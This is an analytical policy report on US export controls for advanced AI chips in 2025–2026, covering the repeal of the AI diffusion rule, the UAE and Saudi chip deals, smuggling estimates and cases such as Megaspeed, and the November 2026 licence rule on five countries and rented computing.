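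The controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in force. Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia again needed no licence, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still did. Kirkland & Ellis describe three pieces of guidance that BIS issued alongside the announcement:

- Exporters might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they knew it would train models for Chinese customers with military-intelligence or weapons uses.
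- Sellers should watch for 11 new warning signs of diversion, such as a residential delivery address.
- Companies that used Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because BIS thought it likely that factories had made those chips without the licences that its direct product rules required.

BIS had therefore dropped the country caps but still claimed authority over chips made abroad. Kirkland & Ellis also noted speculation that each foreign government would now negotiate its own access to American chips.

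## Country-by-country deals after the tiers were dropped

American officials were already negotiating with Gulf governments when they dropped the tiers. On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. An agreement with Saudi Arabia followed in November. BIS had promised a general replacement for the tiers, but on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

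### A rule that BIS did not enforce

BIS had announced the end of the tiers in a press release, which cannot amend a regulation. The diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026 (Miller Chevalier, 2026). Exporters therefore had to check both the text of the regulations and which parts BIS had said it would enforce. For the strongest class of chips, the two differed as follows in June 2026.

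| Buyer | Text of the regulations | BIS practice |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | Licence, unless an exception applies | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, unless an exception applies | No licence |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence, unless an exception applies | Licence |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |

In practice BIS had gone back to the requirements of October 2023. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this left companies to judge the risks. BIS had said it would not punish a seller that shipped chips to Poland without a licence, but the law had not changed.

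### Chinese companies outside China

The requirement in the last row of the table caused the most trouble. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to sell AI chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the strongest chips only, into its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied. The requirement for the next class of chips down was not in doubt, because the diffusion rule had not moved it.

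BIS took a year to settle the question. On 31 May 2026, it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the old requirement still applied. Two days earlier, an anonymous memo had begun circulating in Washington claiming that Chinese companies could now buy the best chips freely abroad, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that officials disagreed about whether BIS had left a gap.

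Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but it comes from one unnamed source quoted in the *South China Morning Post*. BIS did not try to recover the chips, and it told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing what they had until further notice.

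The unenforced rule also weakened the due-diligence rule for foundries, because presuming that a chip is controlled has little effect if controlled chips need no licence for their destination. A foundry could deliver AI chips to an unvetted company in Singapore without applying to BIS, as long as it did not know that the company was a front for a Chinese buyer. The Republican-chaired House Select Committee on China traced this problem to the way the diffusion rule had absorbed the earlier controls. A letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said on 17 July that the gap was still open. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal anyway. He is probably right about the law, but that does not help a foundry recognise a front company, which TSMC had failed to do with Sophgo.

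### The warning about Huawei's chips

On the day it dropped the tiers, BIS also warned companies everywhere about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) based the warning on GP10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing that its export broke American law.

1. A Chinese company that designs an advanced AI chip probably uses American software, or has the chip made on equipment derived from American technology. The chip is then subject to the EAR under the direct product rules.
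2. The designer probably needed a BIS licence to send its files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send back the finished chips. Huawei's part in the deal would require a licence as well.
3. Without those licences, the chip is the product of a violation, and anyone who knowingly buys, stores, finances, services or uses it commits another.

BIS announced that a violation was highly probable for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which made it hard for a buyer to deny having "knowledge" of one. The law firm Hughes Hubbard calls the announcement the first guidance of its kind. A Kenyan university that bought an Ascend server from a local dealer could in theory face American penalties, even if no American took part in the sale. BIS exempted only people who obtained a chip to test or take apart.

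Earlier direct product rules mainly restricted the companies that made and sold a chip. This guidance applied the same claim of jurisdiction to the chip's users, who are much harder for BIS to find. A user who buys nothing American also has little to lose.

The original press release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The Japan Times reported that the Commerce Department deleted that phrase within days. The revised version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese AI chips. But BIS kept the presumption in the guidance, so the legal risk to a buyer was much the same as before.

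China's Commerce Ministry said the new wording left the measure just as discriminatory, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025), and accused Washington of undermining the tariff truce the two countries had just reached in Geneva. On 21 May it went further and said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's anti-foreign sanctions law (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025)). A data-centre company with business in both countries now risked American penalties if it used Ascend chips and Chinese penalties if it refused to, though it could reduce the second risk by saying that it preferred Nvidia's chips.

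Malaysia was drawn into the dispute almost at once, when its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said on 19 May that a national AI programme would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office later withdrew the remarks. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, so the guidance had not stopped any known sale. But the retraction suggests that Malaysian officials did not want to be seen choosing Huawei that week. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech as a reason for having repealed the tiers.

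### What the Emirates promised and received

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) sets out plans for the Abu Dhabi campus to use 5 gigawatts of power, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus. The announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promises checks on who their customers are.

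In return the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that the country might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. According to other reports at the time, a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The two governments did not publish these numbers.

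Licences came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and had received permission that September for 60,400 more. Later in November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe and was still discussing with the company. G42 (2025) said the decision would speed up the 1-gigawatt cluster it was building for OpenAI.

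On 10 July 2026 BIS largely stopped requiring licences from the buyers it trusted in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced chips there without a licence. Every other buyer still needs one, although BIS said it would favour applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

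G42 and Core42 may lose this status on 6 April 2027. By then they must either apply again or "become U.S. companies", a phrase BIS has not defined. It could mean moving their headquarters, accepting American owners or registering a new parent company in Delaware, and each would give Washington a different degree of control.

BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's export controls, its investment in the United States and its help in the American military campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran.

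### Saudi Arabia's narrower agreement

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department attached the same kind of undisclosed conditions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was in Washington that week to sign an AI partnership, and he raised Saudi Arabia's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The pledge covered investment across the whole economy and had no published link to the number of chips.

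Humain had plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* on the news aggregator Particle.news, and its licence covered about 6% of them. As of July 2026 Saudi Arabia had no equivalent of the Emirati rule, and Humain still had to apply for each licence. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's terms to become the template for other Gulf countries.

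Neither Gulf government appears to have published a count of the chips delivered by early December 2026. The Emirati ambassador said that the campus would have its first 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). That is enough for about 100,000 GB300 chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, or nearly three times the number approved for G42 in 2025. In October 2026 Nvidia said the Iran conflict had not changed its plans in the region (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A month later Hancock wrote that trouble at Nvidia itself might complicate those plans (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

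### What the tiers would have allowed

Both Gulf countries were in the middle tier of the diffusion rule. Counted as one processor, a GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, so dividing the old limits by 60,000 gives the number of GB300s the UAE could have had.

| Route or agreement | GB300s |
|---|---|
| Tiers: ordinary licences for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 13,200 |
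| Tiers: the same, after government assurances | 26,300 |
| Tiers: G42 as a national operator, end of 2025 | 26,300 |
| Tiers: G42 as a national operator, end of 2026 | 71,200 |
| Tiers: G42 as a national operator, 2027 | 84,300 |
| Agreement: licensed to G42, November 2025 | 35,000 |
| Agreement: reported total for the country | 500,000 a year |

The 35,000 chips licensed in 2025 were close to what the tiers would have allowed G42. They exceeded its possible limit for that year but would have fitted under the limit for the end of 2026. G42's fifth of the reported total, however, was 100,000 chips a year, which would have exceeded its 2027 limit within the first twelve months. To install the other 400,000 in the UAE, American companies would have needed 5.7 million GB300s worldwide, because they could place no more than 7% of their chips in a single middle-tier country.

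The diffusion rule also required American operators to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones serves a similar purpose, but it does not limit how much an American company can build abroad. In July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to restore the parts of the rule that discouraged companies from moving AI infrastructure overseas (Export Compliance Daily, *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

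### Malaysia's permit rule and two abandoned drafts

Malaysia had less to offer than the Gulf states and faced the threat of new restrictions instead. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, because officials suspected that companies there were passing them on to China. The draft would also have formally repealed the diffusion rule. It exempted chips going to the region for packaging and gave companies from the United States and friendly countries a grace period of a few months.

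On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, now needed a Malaysian permit. It relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which requires traders to give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused. Malaysia thus went beyond tolerating American controls and partly matched them in its own law, since a trader who secretly sent Nvidia servers to China could now be breaking Malaysian law as well as American law. But the permit applied only to chips that left Malaysia, so a Chinese company could still rent chips that stayed there.

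BIS never issued the draft. Malaysia's new rule may have been one reason, but the United States was also in trade talks with both Malaysia and China that summer. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it promised to align with American export controls in return for limits on American tariffs. The agreement had not come into force by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had been Malaysia's main reason to sign.

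A broader draft leaked in March 2026. According to Bloomberg and Reuters, it would have required permission to export AI chips to any country, including allies, with a light review for installations of up to about 1,000 GB300s. If one owner had more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. This would have made the terms of the Emirati deal a general rule. The upper threshold was about fifteen times the old basic allocation for a middle-tier country, but France and Japan would have lost their exemption. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from review by other agencies within about ten days of the first reports.

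### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched a looser kind of grouping, a partnership on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI called Pax Silica. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then.

The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Members say they will protect sensitive technology and work together on investment, but they share no control list and do not promise to refuse any particular export. Joining did not free a country from American licensing. When BIS gave its reasons for upgrading the UAE in July 2026, it did not mention Pax Silica. The group may make later agreements easier to reach, but signing did not change the legal duties of Japanese or Korean companies.

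### Bargains and predictability

A separate agreement let Washington ask for terms that would have been hard to write into a tier. The UAE promised to finance American data centres, and its leading AI company may have to become an American company. BIS can also let G42's status lapse without reclassifying the whole country. The Emirati government, which hosts an American export control officer, has a direct interest in making sure its companies follow the rules, because it could lose the campus over a scandal.

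Supporters also hope the Gulf terms will spread. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that codifying security standards encourages emerging markets to choose American over Chinese technology. The argument would be more persuasive if the standards were public, as those in the diffusion rule were. The Commerce Department has not published the conditions it set for G42 and Humain, so other buyers cannot prepare to meet them.

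Sellers can also no longer tell from a country's group whether buyers there need a licence. BIS moved the UAE into group A:5, which would normally have freed it from the chip licence requirement. It then named the UAE in the regulations to keep that requirement for everyone not on the approved list.

BIS was unpredictable in other ways too. In another part of its May 2025 guidance, it warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for supplying chips for certain Chinese uses even if the company had broken no rule, as the law firm Reed Smith (2025) explains. Poland and Switzerland could buy chips freely only as long as BIS chose not to enforce a regulation, so they still had no assurance about their supply in 2028.

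The incentives for other governments were also poor. Money and military help evidently mattered a great deal in the UAE's case, and few countries can offer either on that scale. Malaysia tightened its own law within days of an American threat, the kind of conduct Washington says it wants, but BIS still imposed a licence requirement on it in November 2026.

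## The November 2026 rule on five countries and rented computing

On 19 November 2026, a rule took effect that put Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under a licence requirement and restricted foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS was trying to stop two ways that Chinese companies had been getting advanced chips. Some used chips smuggled into China, and others rented chips that stayed abroad.

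### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every figure is an estimate. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed one. It estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

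Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips described in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption was that reporters and investigators had caught about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by each dealer's likely sales. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

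The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate. The true total would be close to the reported cases if investigators had caught 80% of the trade, but several times larger if they had caught 10%. Two cases account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, and both were unproven when Epoch published it.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent.

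Customs records offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) found a much larger gap for Taiwan, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade as Taiwan did. Part of the Taiwanese gap does not reflect smuggling, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence of smuggling, since servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

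Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be the larger amount. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts rented foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

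### The court cases and Megaspeed

The largest smuggling cases are still allegations, and the admitted ones are small. A plea deal concerning the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a pass-through company, but states outright only that $510 million worth reached China. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok company, Grunewald writes. Running $2.5 billion worth of servers would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

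Singapore prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's early cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Most of these cases began with a little-known company that ordered far more chips than its visible business could use. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other purchases, including some by Chinese universities, and attributes them to gaps between different countries' rules and enforcement.

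The best-documented case of renting is Megaspeed, a company with headquarters in Singapore and close ties to China. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and it rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal because Megaspeed's headquarters were outside China. But Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as security, which made the arrangement close to ownership. By Grunewald's estimate, only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips had entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025, less than a third of the number of chips Megaspeed had imported.

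American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. When Nvidia checked the company's sites in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

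The 50,000 chips make up more than a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's table. If Nvidia is right, the national estimate should fall somewhat, but by less than a third, because Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of the chips reached China. Megaspeed had already received its chips when BIS added it and six affiliates to the Entity List in late November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

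### Why export law did not cover renting

American export law applies mainly to things that move, such as machines, software and technical drawings. A customer in Shanghai can run a program on a chip in a Johor data centre without ever receiving the chip. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

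The advice made little difference to AI while BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After October 2023, it meant that the controls restricted owning chips much more than using them. A Chinese company needed an American licence to buy a thousand H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could usually rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner without one.

Members of Congress wanted to close the gap by changing the statute. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* sets out the changes.

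BIS therefore had to use its existing powers. Its November rule requires a licence to deliver a chip to a data centre when the supplier knows that the centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS already controlled other exports according to their final use, and the new rule treats renting to such a company as a use of the chip. The rule does not require a licence for the rental itself, so most of the 2009 advice still applies to ordinary cloud services.

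It also leaves a gap within the United States. Moving a chip between American buildings is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### A licence for five countries

BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated 15 November and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that about their own regulations. The rule took effect before the public could comment, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

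The simpler half of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Transfers within those countries also need a licence. BIS justifies the requirement by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

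A buyer does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian, French or Japanese company there must wait for a licence from BIS. Under the tiers of the AI diffusion rule, companies from 18 partner countries could have qualified alongside American ones to build in Malaysia, so they are worse off on this point under the new rule.

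Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, calls the exclusion a five-country carve-out for the largest American cloud companies. BIS may have a security reason for the exclusion, because it can reach an American parent company much more easily than a Singaporean one. But the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage, regardless of how carefully a foreign company guards its chips.

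The rule also tightens the January 2025 due-diligence rule for foundries. Chip designers in countries with a licence requirement have fewer ways to show that a chip is too weak to be controlled. Singapore is now on the list, so a foundry can no longer send an AI chip to an unvetted company there on the ground that shipments to Singapore need no licence.

### Data centres with Chinese customers

The other half of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries in Group D:5, which include China. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. The rule also covers indirect access through another cloud company. Officials will review applications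 case by case.

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide before the requirement applies.

| Chip | TPP per chip (approximate) | Chips within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

This limit is low. Under the tiers, a single buyer in a middle-tier country could have ordered more than twice as much each year without a licence. A developer running 758 H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI diffusion rule began to control a model's weights. A Chinese company could still use that many chips to adapt an existing model or to run one for a modest number of users.

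The rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could divide a large cluster into several small ones on paper. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and identifies the threshold and the way sites are added together as subjects for comments.

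The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. Under the EAR, changing how an item is used within one foreign country can count as a transfer. A Thai company that legally bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for Thai customers would therefore need an American licence to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with BIS. It also could not rely on the de minimis rule by arguing that the chips are now a small part of a foreign-made system.

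Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after that, they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS expects to punish them mainly by withholding new chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Operators may therefore worry that applying for a licence will draw attention to their past contracts.

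The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat as advanced AI models. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and social media companies with many foreign users from moving all their computing. But the same chips can often recommend videos one day and train a language model the next, so applying the exemption requires knowing what a customer runs.

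### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November rule formally ended the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, most of the related licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Sellers no longer have to check both the regulations and a press release to find out whether a sale to a Polish buyer, for example, needs a licence.

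The repeal also made the rules stricter for some buyers. A Malaysian university could have ordered up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the tiers' exception for small orders, but it may now need a licence for a single server.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule: the licence exception for chips moving through the production chain and the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced computing. Before January 2025, that direct product rule had covered chips going to certain country groups and to Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. The diffusion rule extended it to every destination.

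The wider scope matters even for Nvidia, because many of its chips never enter the United States. If BIS had restored the old scope, American law might not have covered a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Singapore, or its owner's later decision to rent it to a Chinese company. BIS has dropped the worldwide licence requirement, but keeping the worldwide scope also lets it extend the requirement to another country by naming it.

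### Whether the five countries are a new tier

The five countries form a tier in practice, because BIS gives them all the same access to advanced chips. All five had been in the middle tier of the diffusion rule. The new list and the older country groups together create several levels of access to the best AI chips.

| Countries | Licence for the best AI chips, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including Japan, Poland and Switzerland | Not for most buyers |
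| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for American-headquartered companies |
| UAE | Yes, except for buyers that BIS has named |
| Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and others in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes |
| China and others in Group D:5, and Macau | Yes, under the strictest review |

The new arrangement still differs from the tiers of January 2025, which put a country in the middle tier unless BIS had selected it for the top one. About 150 governments therefore had reason to feel slighted. The requirement now applies only to countries that BIS names, so Washington has offended five governments instead of most of the world. BIS has also set no national caps, so a government with a good case could in principle receive any number of chips, but it has no published number to plan around.

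The grounds for inclusion are also narrower. BIS cites only diversion, whereas the top tier had also depended on whether a country's companies would use AI to support American security interests. That makes the list easier to defend for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain because the published cases are concentrated in Southeast Asia. Friendly relations with the United States did not keep Singapore off the list. It was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and lost its licence-free access less than a year later.

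BIS also threatens governments directly. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. Companies and individuals in those countries could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. Earlier direct product rules mostly threatened companies and left each government to decide whether to help. Under this rule, a government that leaves compliance to its companies could be punished if some of them do not comply. The rule's summary lists these penalties but no reward for governments that pass matching controls, whereas the Russia rules of 2022 offered an exemption.

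### What the five governments said

None of the five countries is known to have told its companies to disobey the rule. Singapore's government said on 16 November that it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The statement treats the rule as a foreign law that companies should respect, but does not promise to put the same restrictions into Singaporean law.

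Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, went a little further, saying that Thailand did not want to become a hub for sending American goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Brazil's government does not appear to have taken a detailed public position by early December 2026.

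Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply, but on 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set limits on Malaysia's cooperation in a statement to parliament. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States. It would not accept anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had already told President Trump this in Manila.

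Anwar was describing negotiations that cover more than the November rule, which restricts chips going into data centres and does not require Malaysian factories to export only to the United States. His limits therefore do not directly contradict the rule, but they suggest that Malaysia will not pass a law against Chinese companies as a group. Washington would probably need such a law if it wanted Malaysian officials to police Chinese customers of Malaysian data centres. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia still needs an American licence for advanced chips, but without such a law, BIS would have to enforce that requirement without the Malaysian police.

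He also defended the concessions on economic grounds, citing a $15 billion Google project and saying that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. If China set similar conditions for its own investors, he said, that would be a matter for the companies. China's May 2025 warning against helping to carry out American chip measures already puts the companies at some risk, since it could apply to a data centre that ends a Chinese customer's contract.

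### How the industry reacted

Companies reacted faster than the governments did. On 17 November, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned customers they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients. By 26 November, server makers including Dell and Super Micro had reportedly received instructions to suspend shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). That article does not mention Brazil.

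If the reports are right, the companies stopped more trade than the rule forbids, since sellers can still apply for a licence and American-owned data centres do not need one. TSMC had been similarly cautious with Chinese designers. Nvidia had particular reason to be cautious because American officials were already examining its sales to Megaspeed.

The effects soon spread to companies that BIS does not regulate directly. According to Nanos and colleagues, banks have reportedly paused lending to data centres that serve Chinese customers, and some of the operators want to sell their Nvidia chips. A bank that has lent against a data centre has to consider whether the owner can keep its largest tenant and buy the next generation of chips.

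Some operators are waiting to see what happens. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule is still interim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it as an "important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### What enforcement needs on the ground

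The licence requirement for new chips is the easiest part of the rule to enforce. Nvidia designs most of the chips, a fairly small number of companies build them into servers, and most of those companies have a lot to lose in the United States. BIS can examine their orders before anything ships. It needs much more help after a chip arrives, and what kind depends on whether the owner is suspected of moving the chip or of renting it out.

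When BIS suspects smuggling, someone has to inspect the site. In 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks without the AI chips, which suggests that the chips had never been installed there. American investigators could not have forced their way in themselves. CNAS (2025) calls BIS under-resourced and notes that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though it had taken on the Russia controls and many of the chip controls since 2022.

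Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed are a poor substitute for an official inspection. Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers, and its first count missed 50,000 chips, most of which it later said it had found. An independent inspector with access to serial numbers, warehouse records and electricity bills could probably have settled the matter sooner. A very low electricity bill, for example, would show that a warehouse was not running the thousands of AI chips its operator claimed.

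Inspectors can use customs data to decide where to look. On 13 November, before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officers whether imported chips had left the country again and, if so, whether legally. A gap between two countries' trade figures, like the one Juniewicz found, can show that the problem is large, but it appears months after the shipments and does not identify a seller. This evidence would also disappear if China stopped publishing detailed import records, as Russia has.

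Local prosecutors can act only under local law. Singapore's case over Aperia began with fraud charges, which allege that the accused misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fraud law lets Singapore punish some diversion without adopting the American control, but only when someone has lied to a supplier. Malaysia can act more directly under its 2025 permit requirement, which covers American AI chips that leave the country.

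Renting is harder to police, because the chips stay where they are and their owner may be breaking no local law. To enforce the 12 million TPP limit, an inspector has to know who the customers are, who ultimately owns them, how much computing power each gets and, because recommender systems are exempt, what they use it for. Only the operator has most of that information. The diffusion rule would have required large authorised operators to open their records to BIS. Under the November rule, BIS can attach similar conditions to a licence, but an operator that never applies for one hasn't agreed to them.

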